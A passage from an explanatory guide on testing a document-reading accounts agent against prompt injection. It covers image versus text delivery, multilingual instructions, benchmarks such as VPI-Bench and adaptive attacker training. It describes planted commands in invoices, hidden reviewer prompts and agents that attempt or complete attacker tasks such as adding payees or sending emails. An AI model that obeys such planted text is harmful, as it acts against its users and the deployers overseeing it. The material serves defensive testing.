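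A tester should score what the model does, even when its written reasoning mentions the attack, because a model can recognise a risk and still fail to avoid it. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, a text model working as an agent. The experiment covered 634 turns that contained an injection and that a detector reading the model's internal state had flagged. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took an action that did nothing to avoid it.

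### When OCR comes first

Liu and colleagues measured how much more often Qwen obeys commands in a transcript than in the page image it came from. They ran OCR on page images containing append and format commands and gave Qwen the results as text. On the 89 documents with a usable result in every condition, Qwen carried out the commands 1.11% of the time when given the images, 41.80% when given the OCR transcripts and 70.96% when given the original text.

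OCR errors protected Qwen only a little. When the researchers corrected the errors in the planted command, the rate at which Qwen reproduced the exact marker rose by 14 points, but the rate at which it attempted the operation rose by only 3 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

An OCR step can thus make a model follow an attack that it would otherwise have ignored, but OCR also has advantages. *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2026) compared page images with OCR text on four commercial models. When the models received only the relevant pages, text cost $0.61 per 100 questions and images cost $0.91. Images gave more accurate answers, averaging 71% against 61% for text on a company's internal support articles. Across the tests, the models answered between 19% and 25% of questions correctly from only one of the two forms.

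Some models do better at legitimate tasks when they transcribe the image first. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had models transcribe an image in one pass and solve the task from the transcript in another. InternVL3-8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 43% to 88%. That result alone would give a developer good reason to adopt the two-pass design, but the design also gives any command planted in the image the authority of text. The researchers didn't test injections, so the effect on that model's security is unknown.

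Applications that send both text and page images need a third test condition that combines them. Liu and colleagues didn't test the combination, and there is no reason to expect it to be as safe as the safer form alone when the command appears in both. Adding text doesn't always improve accuracy. In the comparison by Pottanigari and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.4's score on the support articles by about 6 points but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by about 7 on long PDFs supplied in full.

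### Where the command sits inside the model

In the earlier blocking experiment, a text command influenced Qwen only through its own positions in the input, while an image command also influenced it through other parts of the page. Liu and colleagues tested this further by swapping information between documents, each containing two codes and a command to output one of them. While Qwen processed one document, they replaced the model's internal data at the command's position with data from a version that asked for the other code. This switched the reply to the other code for text but not for images, because the rest of the page image still carried the original request. The researchers then blocked the image command's own position and replaced the visual data for the rest of the page. Data from a clean page stopped the command from working, and data from a page requesting the other code made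 Qwen output that code.

All of this comes from one open model, and others may differ. In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) examined five open models to find where in the network text read from an image starts to influence the model. For photographs of signs and labels, this point was typically around the middle of the network in Qwen models and much earlier in Phi-4 and InternVL, which take in visual data differently. It also varied with the type of image.

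In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a related separation between detecting a command and obeying it in five models that read only text. They could detect an attack from the first layer of the network, but could change whether the model complied only by intervening much later in the network. The result is strongest for direct injection, because when they planted commands in retrieved documents, random interference worked as well as their targeted change.

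### Mistakes that make a model look safe

Which of two models appears safer can depend on the kind of command tested. With images, Qwen obeyed append commands 5% of the time and Gemini 47%, but Qwen obeyed replace commands 78% of the time and Gemini almost never. Tests of the accounts agent should reflect the risks it faces, such as a changed account number, an extra payee and a deleted payment.

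The planted action should usually be harmless. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that testing with an obviously malicious goal confuses resistance to injected instructions with refusal to do harm, because a model may accept the attacker's instruction but still refuse to do damage.

Testing with one fixed attack can also make a model look safer than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that defeating a single fixed strategy is usually straightforward. Liu and colleagues built 16 versions of each command, ranked them on 30 documents and tried the best ones in order on 60 others. With one try, the append command's success rate against Qwen was 37 percentage points lower on images than on text. With eight tries, the difference was 3 points, and the format command's success rate reached 100% on both. For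 Gemini, the gap between images and text closed in the same way for append and format but remained for replace. For GPT-5-nano, it remained for all three commands.

Real attackers can adapt their attacks instead of working through a fixed list. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had teams of AI agents revise their attacks after seeing how the target responded, in 100 text-only scenarios with tools. When the attackers ran on weaker Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack within 150 tries. When they ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, it resisted in 87 scenarios, and in 66 when the attackers had up to 320 tries. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash resisted in only one of the 100 scenarios, although it had followed the replace command in fewer than 4% of text documents in the fixed test by Liu and colleagues. The tasks differ, but the contrast shows that a model that rarely follows a fixed command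 may still be vulnerable to attacks that adapt.

A supplier gets another try with every invoice. If each try succeeds 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in twelve monthly invoices is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

In practice the tries aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better. A test report should always give the number of tries alongside the success rate.

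Easy questions can fail to reveal how much accuracy a model loses when it reads images instead of text. For each document, Liu and colleagues wrote an additional question that required two separate pieces of evidence. Qwen's F1 on these questions fell from 59 with text to 37 with images, although it had lost almost nothing on the original questions. GPT-5-nano's fell from 87 to 77, and the other four models lost little or nothing. The accounts agent combines evidence whenever it checks an invoice total against its line items or a purchase order, so the company's test should include questions that require this. *Found but Not Read* (2026) checks for this problem by having the model answer the same question from page images alone, then from the images and text extracted from them. Any improvement suggests that the images contained evidence the model didn't use.

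Clean, computer-generated pages are a poor substitute for real documents. Sun and colleagues found that changing the font alone changed accuracy by up to 47 points, and that handwriting lowered it most. On real pages from research papers, almost all of their models did better with images than with text. The mock invoices therefore need the company's usual fonts, stamps and scanner, and some handwriting if suppliers use it.

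Finally, a score of zero should be reported with its sample size. If a test finds no successful attacks in $n$ independent documents, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. That limit is about 1.6% for 191 documents and 10% for 30 invoices in one language.

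## Testing across languages and scripts

The matched test described earlier used English documents, so its results may not apply to a command in Thai or Arabic. For each language, the company needs to know whether the model can read the script in an image, whether it obeys instructions in that language, and whether the filters and staff would recognise such an instruction. An attack does harm only if the model reads the instruction, obeys it, and the safeguards miss it:

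$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{obey} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{missed} \mid \text{read and obeyed})$$

The rates in the following table are invented to show how the three factors combine.

| Language of the instruction | Model reads it | Model obeys once it has read it | Safeguards miss it | Attack gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| One the model reads well and the safeguards read badly | 95% | 4% | 60% | 2.3% |
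| One that both read badly | 20% | 4% | 95% | 0.8% |

The model in this example obeys instructions in English most often, but the second language is more than four times as dangerous as English. The third looks fairly safe only because the model can't read it. If an upgrade raised the model's reading rate for that language to 95% and the company didn't change its safeguards, 3.6% of attacks in that language would get through. Attackers can also use languages other than the three that the suppliers use.

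### Reading the script

A model can look safe in a language because it reads that language badly. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested whether three open models would follow harmful requests written in images in 12 languages, including Arabic. Two of them, PALO and Parrot, had learned most of their languages late in training. They read English reliably but could rarely read other scripts. In those scripts they gave few harmful answers but also seldom refused, so they had probably missed the request. Malik and colleagues call this "safety-by-failure".

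The third model, Qwen3-VL, saw multilingual material throughout its training. Unlike PALO and Parrot, it gave the fewest harmful answers in English, and it gave the most in languages where those two had seemed safest. Although this was a jailbreak test, it shows how a weakness hidden by poor reading can appear as a model's reading improves.

Models have had difficulty reading Arabic and Thai. KITAB-Bench, a 2025 Arabic benchmark by Ahmed Heakl and colleagues, found that vision-language models made far fewer character errors than traditional OCR programs. But the best model at converting its PDFs to structured text, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached only 65% accuracy, and misread numerals were a common problem. In ThaiOCRBench, published the same year by Surapon Nonesung and colleagues, open models trailed commercial ones most on exact text recognition and handwriting. Newer models probably read both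 scripts better, but the company should test them on its own scans.

The F1 score used earlier is a poor measure for this, because it compares words and Thai doesn't put spaces between them. Software that splits text at spaces would treat a whole Thai phrase as one word and mark it wrong for a single misread letter. A measure based on characters works in any script. One example is the normalised edit distance,

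$$\text{NLD}(y,t) = \frac{\text{lev}(y,t)}{\max(|y|,|t|)}$$

where $t$ is the correct text, $y$ is the model's transcript, and $\text{lev}$ counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. A score of 0 is a perfect copy.

An average over the page can still hide the errors that matter most. On a page of 800 characters, one wrong digit in the account number adds only about 0.001 to the distance, but it misdirects the payment. The company should therefore score account numbers, amounts and dates separately and require an exact match. It first has to decide which written forms count as the same value, because Arabic invoices may use Arabic-Indic digits, and Thai invoices often give the year in the Buddhist calendar, in which 2026 is 2569.

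Text that mixes scripts needs its own test cases. Arabic runs from right to left, but numbers and Latin-letter codes within it run from left to right. A model or OCR program can recognise every character and still put the pieces in the wrong order, for example by attaching an amount to the wrong label.

### Obeying the instruction

In *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025) had a Llama 3 model review 484 papers accepted by a machine learning conference. They then added white text at the bottom of each paper's first page telling the reviewer to reject the paper and give it a low score. They wrote the instruction in English and machine-translated it into Japanese, Chinese and Arabic. At first glance, the results seem to suggest that hidden prompts in Arabic are harmless.

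| Language of the hidden instruction | Average change in score (out of 10) | Decision became harsher | Accepted paper became a strong reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99.2% | 52.5% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.0% | 42.4% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 88.0% | 22.1% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 19.8% | 0% |

The last column is a share of all 484 papers, not only those that the model had first accepted.

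The Arabic text still changed the decision on 37% of papers, but almost as many decisions became more lenient as became harsher. Llama 3 evidently reacted to the extra text without following the instruction. The experiment can't show whether the model understood the Arabic and ignored it, failed to understand it, or received damaged characters when software extracted the text from the PDF. The experiment also tested only one wording on one model, which received extracted text rather than page images.

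Arabic instructions worked on a different model. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) had two open models judge how well passages of text matched a search query. They planted instructions in eight languages to inflate the ratings. The table shows the percentage of passages that each model rated higher than human judges had.

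| Language of the instruction | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 22 | 26 |
| English | 69 | 54 |
| Russian | 38 | 62 |
| Vietnamese | 28 | 54 |
| Hebrew | 28 | 51 |
| Arabic | 25 | 50 |
| Thai | 22 | 43 |
| Irish | 21 | 31 |
| Swahili | 18 | 35 |

On GPT-OSS, Thai instructions had no visible effect and Arabic ones had very little. On Qwen3, Arabic instructions nearly doubled the share of overrated passages, and Russian ones worked better than English. The paper elsewhere gives the rates without an instruction as 19% and 23%, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between the two models is much larger. A company that tested its agent on GPT-OSS and then switched to Qwen3 could not rely on its old results for Arabic or Thai.

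Translating English attacks is a weak way to test other languages. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) did this with text attacks that tried to make Gemini 2.0 reveal a passport number. In German, Spanish, French and Chinese, 74% of the attacks succeeded less often than in English, especially those that had worked best. Some weak attacks succeeded more often, most of all in Chinese. Part of this pattern may arise because the wordings came from a search in English, and the highest success rates had the most room to fall after any rewording. A search conducted in Thai from the start might find attacks that translation would not produce.

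In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) separately tested whether the language of the text around an instruction affects an attack. Their attack makes an AI assistant save a false fact about the user, which can influence later conversations. They planted it, in English, in 200 documents across 20 languages, ten per language. Without any defense, it succeeded on 99.5% of the documents with GPT-5.5, 90% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 66% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the main tests, which used English documents, the rate for GPT-5.5 was 99.8%. Surrounding text in another language thus gave little protection against an English instruction, but the experiment did not test instructions written in the other 20 languages.

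Pulipaka and colleagues also tried defensive system prompts on the same documents. The best one cut the original attack's success rate to between 0% and 7.5%, depending on the model. A version of the attack revised to get past defenses still succeeded 55.5% of the time against Kimi-K2.6.

Small studies can easily produce a false ranking of languages. Madhusudhanan (2026), in *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish*, tested Sarvam-105B on eight scenarios in English, Tamil and Tanglish, a mix of the two. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 16 trials in English, 1 of 16 in Tamil and 5 of 15 in Tanglish. If English and Tamil were equally risky, a gap between them at least this large would still appear about 17% of the time by a standard exact test. Madhusudhanan says the counts don't support a comparison of languages.

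That experiment's design is more useful than its counts. A speaker of the languages checked every version by hand, and each scenario included a control in which the same instruction came from a trusted source. The model followed the instruction in 23 of 24 control trials, so it probably understood the planted versions it ignored. Theocharopoulos and colleagues did not include such a control, so their results don't show whether Llama 3 understood the Arabic.

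Jailbreak studies measure a different behavior, but their results also give reason not to assume a fixed ranking of languages. For *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) tried to get AI agents to carry out illicit tasks in English and six other languages. They found that agents weren't consistently easier to misuse in languages with less training data, whereas earlier work had often found that chatbots were.

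Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, found that single harmful requests translated into four African languages now mostly fail. Longer conversations succeeded much more often, and success correlated closely with translation quality. When native speakers replaced machine translation, the jailbreak rate rose by 12 points in isiXhosa and 13 in isiZulu. It also rose by 15 points in English, which had no translation to improve, so much of the gain probably came from people adapting to the replies. This is a reason to have Thai and Arabic speakers write and revise the test instructions for the accounts agent.

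### Non-English instructions in images

Few studies test injected instructions that appear in images and are written in a language other than English. Three such studies cover Chinese, French and Spanish, but only one gives a success rate for each language. None of the three includes Thai or Arabic, or uses invoices or similar business documents.

In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) put written instructions on objects such as paper bags and posters where a model steering a vehicle would see them. They compared signs in four languages on six older models. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

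| Language of the sign | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3.5 | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95 | 98 | 85 | 98 | 93 | 92 |
| French | 87 | 24 | 33 | 78 | 73 | 18 |
| Spanish | 88 | 23 | 26 | 72 | 67 | 15 |
| Chinese | 88 | 19 | 23 | 58 | 57 | 12 |

English signs worked best on every model. Difficulty reading the script can't explain most of the drop in other languages, because French and Spanish use nearly the same letters as English. With GPT-4 Turbo, the success rate fell by 74 points in French and 79 in Chinese. Ling and colleagues attribute the difference to training data dominated by English. Translation may also have weakened the signs, since their method searches for the most effective wording and a translated sign may lose that advantage. With GPT-4o, the rate fell by only 7 or 8 points in any language, so some models could already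 follow signs in other languages nearly as well as English ones.

*CHAI* (2025) tested signs on models that control vehicles and drones. In a driving scenario, signs in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English all made the model select a left turn. Each result is a single example, so there is no success rate to compare with English.

In the third study, *MM-IFEval-Pro*, Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026) asked models to copy text from an image without acting on it, as an invoice agent does. Each image contained a plainly visible task, such as a request to translate a sentence, and the model was told only to transcribe it. The instruction to transcribe and the text in the image were either both in Chinese or both in English. A transcript passed if its normalised edit distance from the text in the image was below 0.1.

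These items are part of a larger instruction-following benchmark. Including them lowered the overall score of Qwen3-VL-8B from 81.2 to 78.7 and that of MiMo-VL-7B from 71.4 to 64.7, but raised that of MiniCPM-V 4.5 from 73.4 to 76.8. The main results don't show whether Chinese or English tasks distracted the models more. The pass mark also doesn't distinguish a model that carries out the task from one that misreads the text, since both fail. That matters little for clear Chinese print, but in a test with blurred Thai scans the company would have to sort the failed replies by cause.

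### Recognising the instruction

The simplest filter searches for phrases typical of attacks. An English list won't match a Thai sentence, and Vo and colleagues consider it impractical to maintain lists for every language. They also tried PromptArmor, which asks a language model to find and remove planted instructions before the main model reads the passage. With this filter, GPT-OSS overrated 19% to 25% of passages and Qwen3 overrated 28% to 30%, depending on which of the eight languages the instruction was in. English instructions gave the highest rate on both models.

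A filter built on a multilingual model can cover languages that a phrase list misses. However, irrelevant text written to resemble part of the passage got past the filter more easily, with up to 35% of passages overrated on Qwen3. The filter also sometimes deleted or altered legitimate text when there was no attack, which could remove a payment term from an invoice.

Training a detector on several languages doesn't guarantee equal protection in each. *MIPIAD* (Muhtadi and Tazwar, 2026) describes a detector for English and Bangla that combines a small language model with statistics on short sequences of characters. Across seven models, the detector reduced the average rate at which they followed planted instructions from 31% to 21% in English, but only from 26% to 20% in Bangla. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 41% to 11% in English and from 45% to 33% in Bangla. When the detector found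 an attack, it added a warning for the model but didn't block the text, so it may have caught some of the attacks that still succeeded.

The detector's published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it flagged about 11% of clean texts. At that rate, a company handling 1,000 clean invoices a month would have to check more than 100 false alarms. The tests also used machine-translated attacks built from templates, so the detector may perform worse on real attacks.

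Similar scores in both languages can also mislead. Muhtadi and Tazwar measured parity as one minus the difference between the two languages' F1 scores for detection. An English-only detector had a parity score of 0.998 out of 1 because it flagged every text in both languages. A supplier's claim that its filter works "equally well" in Thai and English means little without the detection and false-alarm rates for each language.

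For scans, a text-based filter depends on OCR. If the OCR program garbles Thai text that the agent's vision-language model reads correctly, the filter can miss an instruction that reaches the agent. The filter's makers may have tested it only on clean Thai text, so the company needs to test the OCR program and the filter together on its own scans.

Human reviewers are the least studied of these safeguards. *CHAI* argues that English-speaking bystanders may not understand a Chinese or Spanish sign, but it didn't test this on people. A clerk who can't read Thai may still notice a Thai sentence on an English invoice because it looks out of place, but would have no such clue if the sentence were among other Thai text.

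### A test grid for the accounts agent

The company can cover these cases by varying the language of the document, the language of the planted instruction, and whether the model receives text or an image. The documents are in the suppliers' three languages. The instructions need a fourth language, Japanese in this example, that the model reads well and nobody in the accounts department reads. The user's request and the system prompt stay the same in every test.

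| Document | Planted instruction | Form | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | Text and image | A baseline for the other rows |
| Thai | Thai | Text and image | Whether an order that blends into the page gets through |
| Arabic | Arabic | Text and image | The same, with right-to-left text |
| Thai or Arabic | English | Text and image | Whether foreign surroundings change obedience to an English order |
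| English | Thai or Arabic | Text and image | Whether the model obeys an order in a different language from the rest of the page |
| Thai | Arabic | Text and image | Whether the model obeys when neither language is English |
| Arabic | Thai | Text and image | The same, with the languages reversed |
| English, Thai or Arabic | Japanese | Text and image | Whether an attacker gains by using a language that no approver reads |

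This makes 12 pairs of languages and 24 conditions. With 60 mock invoices in each document language, the company needs 1,440 replies for each planted action, such as adding a payee. If no attack succeeds in a condition, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5%. A company that can't run the full grid could start with the three rows in which the document and the instruction share a language, because those instructions are hardest for a clerk to spot.

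For each condition, the company should record:

- how accurately the model copies the planted passage, and the account number, amount and date on the clean invoice;
- whether it carries out the same instruction when the user gives it directly in that language;
- whether it carries out the planted instruction;
- whether the filter flags the invoice, and how often it flags clean ones in the same language;
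- whether a clerk notices anything wrong when the invoice appears among ordinary ones in a test copy of the portal.

If the model can't copy an instruction, or can't follow it even when the user gives it, the company should repeat the test after every model upgrade. If the model understands Thai but the filter and the clerks miss Thai instructions, the company is protected only if the model rarely follows them. Until the filter improves, the company could send Thai invoices to an approver who reads Thai.

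## Testing complete agents on live screens

A model's reply to one invoice shows only part of how an agent will behave. The accounts agent works through many screens, keeps old screenshots in its input and can click, so it has more chances to follow a planted instruction and more ways to fail while carrying it out. In the matched test described earlier, Claude Haiku 5.5 obeyed none of the commands in page images. But Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that most of Haiku's remaining vulnerability on a benchmark of attacks on agents was in graphical computer use.

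### From a planted instruction to a finished action

An attack on a complete agent has to get through four stages, and it can fail at any of them for reasons that have little to do with security.

| Stage | How the attack could fail by accident | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the instruction | It never scrolls to the foot of the invoice | Whether any image sent to the model contained the text |
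| The model adopts it | The model misreads the text | The first step towards the planted task |
| The model produces a valid action | It clicks beside the "Add payee" button | Whether the portal registered the click |
| The application carries the action out | The session has expired | The portal's database after the run |

A tester who looks only at the database can't tell whether the agent read the instruction and ignored it or never opened the page.

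Researchers therefore often report two rates. With $N$ test cases,

$$\text{AR} = \frac{N_{\text{attempted}}}{N}, \qquad \text{SR} = \frac{N_{\text{successful}}}{N}$$

The attempted rate (AR) is the share of cases in which the agent started the planted task, and the success rate (SR) is the share in which it finished. SR divided by AR gives the share of attempts that the agent completed. If this ratio is low, the agent's mistakes are preventing some of the harm, and a more capable model may do more. An unfinished attempt can also do damage, for example when an agent uploads a private file but fails to delete the original as instructed.

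### VPI-Bench, a worked design

*VPI-BENCH* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases built on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. Each case combines a harmless user request, a web page with a plainly visible planted instruction, and a sandbox that contains what the attacker wants, such as a mock file of bank details. The instruction appears in a pop-up on the shopping, travel and news sites, and in a message on the other two. The agent runs unsupervised. The planted task requires access to the computer's files or programs in 219 cases, and only a browser in the other 87.

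Three language models read the record of each run and voted on whether the agent had attempted and completed the planted task. Their majority vote agreed with human judges on 98% of attempts and 95% of completions. That is accurate enough to measure a success rate of 50% but not 1%, where the models' errors could outnumber the real successes. For the accounts agent, a script that checks the portal's database for a new payee would be more reliable.

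The team tested six browser agents and two computer-use agents. The computer-use agents ran on Anthropic's framework and could control the whole machine. The table covers four of the eight agents. Each cell gives the attempted rate, then the success rate, in percent.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer use | 5.6 / 4.4 | 17.8 / 12.2 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 53.9 / 51.3 | 46.2 / 44.9 |
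| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer use | 47.8 / 31.7 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 38.5 / 37.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 96.5 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 41.7 / 36.7 |
| GPT-5, browser | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 100 / 96.5 | 80.0 / 76.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |

The best-known results are the maximums of 51% for computer use and 100% for browser agents. The published percentages imply that the 51% comes from only 13 Messenger cases, each run three times.

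Sonnet 3.7 appears in both groups, and it did far worse as a browser agent on the shopping, travel and news sites. Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to defenses in Anthropic's framework that the browser agents lacked. But the planted text was also in the pages' HTML, where the browser agents could read it as characters. One browser agent ran on DeepSeek-V3, which can't take images, and it attempted every attack on those three sites. In matched tests, models obey instructions in text more often than instructions in images, so the form of the instruction probably explains some of the difference. The two groups also ran different test cases, and on Messenger the browser version of Sonnet 3.7 was safer. The browser scores therefore can't be used to estimate the risk from images.

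An agent that doesn't attempt an attack hasn't necessarily noticed it. Sonnet 3.5 recognised the attack in about two-thirds of the computer-use cases on Booking and the BBC, but both Sonnet models did so in fewer than 16% of cases on email. Users who relied on these agents to report suspicious emails would have missed most of the attacks.

The team also varied when the agent saw the instruction. In some runs it appeared in the first screenshot, for example as the top email in the inbox, and in others it appeared later. Sonnet 3.7 was more vulnerable to early instructions and Sonnet 3.5 to late ones. A company should test both, because an agent that resists an instruction at the start of a session may still follow one later.

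Adding a warning about attacks to the system prompt lowered the rates for some combinations of agent and site and raised them for others. Warnings may work better on newer models, since the best defensive prompt against the memory attacks described earlier stopped most of the original attacks, though it did not always stop a revised one.

The most important finding for the accounts agent is that the user's own request affects how often an agent attempts a planted task. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the task in 96.67% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in 16.67% when the user asked for a summary. Cao and colleagues conclude that agents are more likely to adopt an instruction that resembles their legitimate task. The experiment covered one model on one site, and part of the difference may arise because an agent replying to emails already has a reason to use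 the send button. Either way, the accounts agent routinely enters bank details, so a test that only asks it to summarise invoices would probably understate its risk.

WASP, a 2025 benchmark by Ivan Evtimov and colleagues, limits the attacker to what an ordinary user can do. It runs on working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for sharing code, where the attacker can post but can't change the rest of the page. Agents started on the planted task in up to 86% of cases, but none completed the attacker's full goal in more than 17%. Evtimov and colleagues called this "security by incompetence" because the agents often weren't capable enough to finish the attack.

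RedTeamCUA, by Zeyi Liao and colleagues, combines copies of websites with a complete virtual desktop, so that an attack can begin on a web page and end in the user's files. It can also start the agent directly on the page with the planted instruction, which distinguishes an agent that resisted the attack from one that never reached it. When started this way, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 42.9% of the attacks, and OpenAI's Operator completed 7.6%. The accounts agent needs full sessions to estimate the present risk, and runs that start with the invoice already open to show what could happen once it navigates better.

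All three benchmarks use readable instructions, so an agent that scores well on them may still be vulnerable to image patches that an attacker has optimized to steer it, such as those in *AgentHijack* (September 2026).

### What newer agents score

Developers have since replaced the models tested in VPI-Bench, and the newer models do much better in the developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives separate rates for computer use and browser use. In the computer-use test, an automated attacker called Shade had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and it had been optimized against those same scenarios. Shade comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The browser test allowed ten attempts in each of 110 environments, using attacks first developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

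The table shows results with the models' extended reasoning on and the extra safeguards against prompt injection off.

| Model | Computer use, attempts that succeeded | Computer use, scenarios breached | Browser use, attempts that succeeded | Browser use, scenarios breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 |
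| Fable 5 | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 |

Sonnet 5 had the best browser result and one of the worst computer-use results, so a company can't choose a model for one kind of work based on its score in the other. The computer-use agents operated a graphical interface. In the browser test, the agents encountered the attacks in screenshots or in page text, and Anthropic reports one combined rate for both.

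No browser attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 when it was protected by Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which check both incoming content and outgoing actions. In the computer-use test, Anthropic added only the safeguards that check incoming content, and Fable 5.1's attack success rate stayed at 0.07%.

Models can rank differently depending on whether attack success is measured by attempts or by scenarios. Fable 5.1's 0.07% means two successes in 2,800 attempts, but they fell in different scenarios, so a persistent attacker eventually got through in two of the 14. Opus 5 had five successes, all in the same scenario, so it did worse than Fable 5.1 by attempts but better by scenarios. Anthropic attributes the difference between the two models to noise. Extra attempts don't make up for a small number of scenarios. If the 14 were a random sample of real tasks, two breaches would be compatible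 with attacks succeeding in anywhere from about 2% to 43% of such tasks.

Successes also cluster. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be

$$1 - 0.953^{10} \approx 38\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.953^{100} \approx 99\%$$

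The measured rate after 100 attempts was much lower because attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. A deployer needs to know whether their intended task is one of the vulnerable ones, and a single average doesn't show that.

Progress during 2026 was fast. VentureBeat reports that in February, attacks on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on. If that test also had 14 scenarios, attacks succeeded in 11 of them, compared with 2 for Fable 5.1 seven months later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, shows that model doing about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through its system card, which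 again has a section on prompt injection that is a good place to start for a company considering the model.

Fable 5.1's safety classifiers send some requests to an older Claude model, which answers instead. In the browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came in sessions where this had happened, and in 20 of those 21, Opus 4.8 was the model that followed the attacker's instructions. If a company will run its agent with this feature on, a test with the feature off doesn't test the same system.

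Other laboratories have published fewer comparable figures. In a comparison of documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI had published one injection test for GPT-5.5, a single score on known attacks through connectors, which link the model to other services. Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models. Google has since tested Gemini 4 Argon against teams of attacking agents, as described earlier, but only on text. Anyone considering a newer model from either company should look for a rate that covers graphical computer use and states the number of attempts, and ask for one if none is published.

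Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect prompt injection allows some comparison between developers. It has 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical computer use, with 1,804 attacks taken from public competitions because they worked on several models. After 15 attempts, the overall attack success rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Fable 5.1's rate was 4.1% for graphical computer use, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use, so the overall figure understates its vulnerability as a screen-reading agent.

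These attacks are fixed, so scores on them go out of date. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Opus 5 when the model came out. In the September edition, which included 670 more attacks, the rate was 4.8%. Scores from different editions shouldn't be compared.

### What training changes

Developers train models to rank instructions by source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranked the developer's instructions first, the user's second, and anything in a web page or tool result last. They planted instructions in such results and trained a model to answer as it would have without them. The model, a version of GPT-3.5, also resisted some types of attack that the training hadn't covered.

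Adversarial training does this with attacks found by searching for the current model's weaknesses. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the process for the agent in OpenAI's web browser:

1. A language model trained as an attacker proposes an injection.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent against it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions.
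3. The attacker revises the injection and tries again, several times, before settling on a final version. Reinforcement learning rewards it for attacks that work.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent to ignore the successful attacks and keep to the user's request, then sets the attacker on the new version.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to find attacks on an agent. In one, a planted email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive, when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. Reinforcement learning suits such attacks because success may depend on dozens of steps and becomes clear only at the end. OpenAI also found strategies that its human testers and outside reports had missed.

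The case for training is that it protects the agent wherever the model reads, even where nobody has built a filter, and deployers can't forget to switch it on. Developers also have advantages over outside attackers. OpenAI's automated attacker sees the agent's private reasoning, which the company hides from users, and can use far more computing power than most criminals have. The attacker used in training also improves as models improve.

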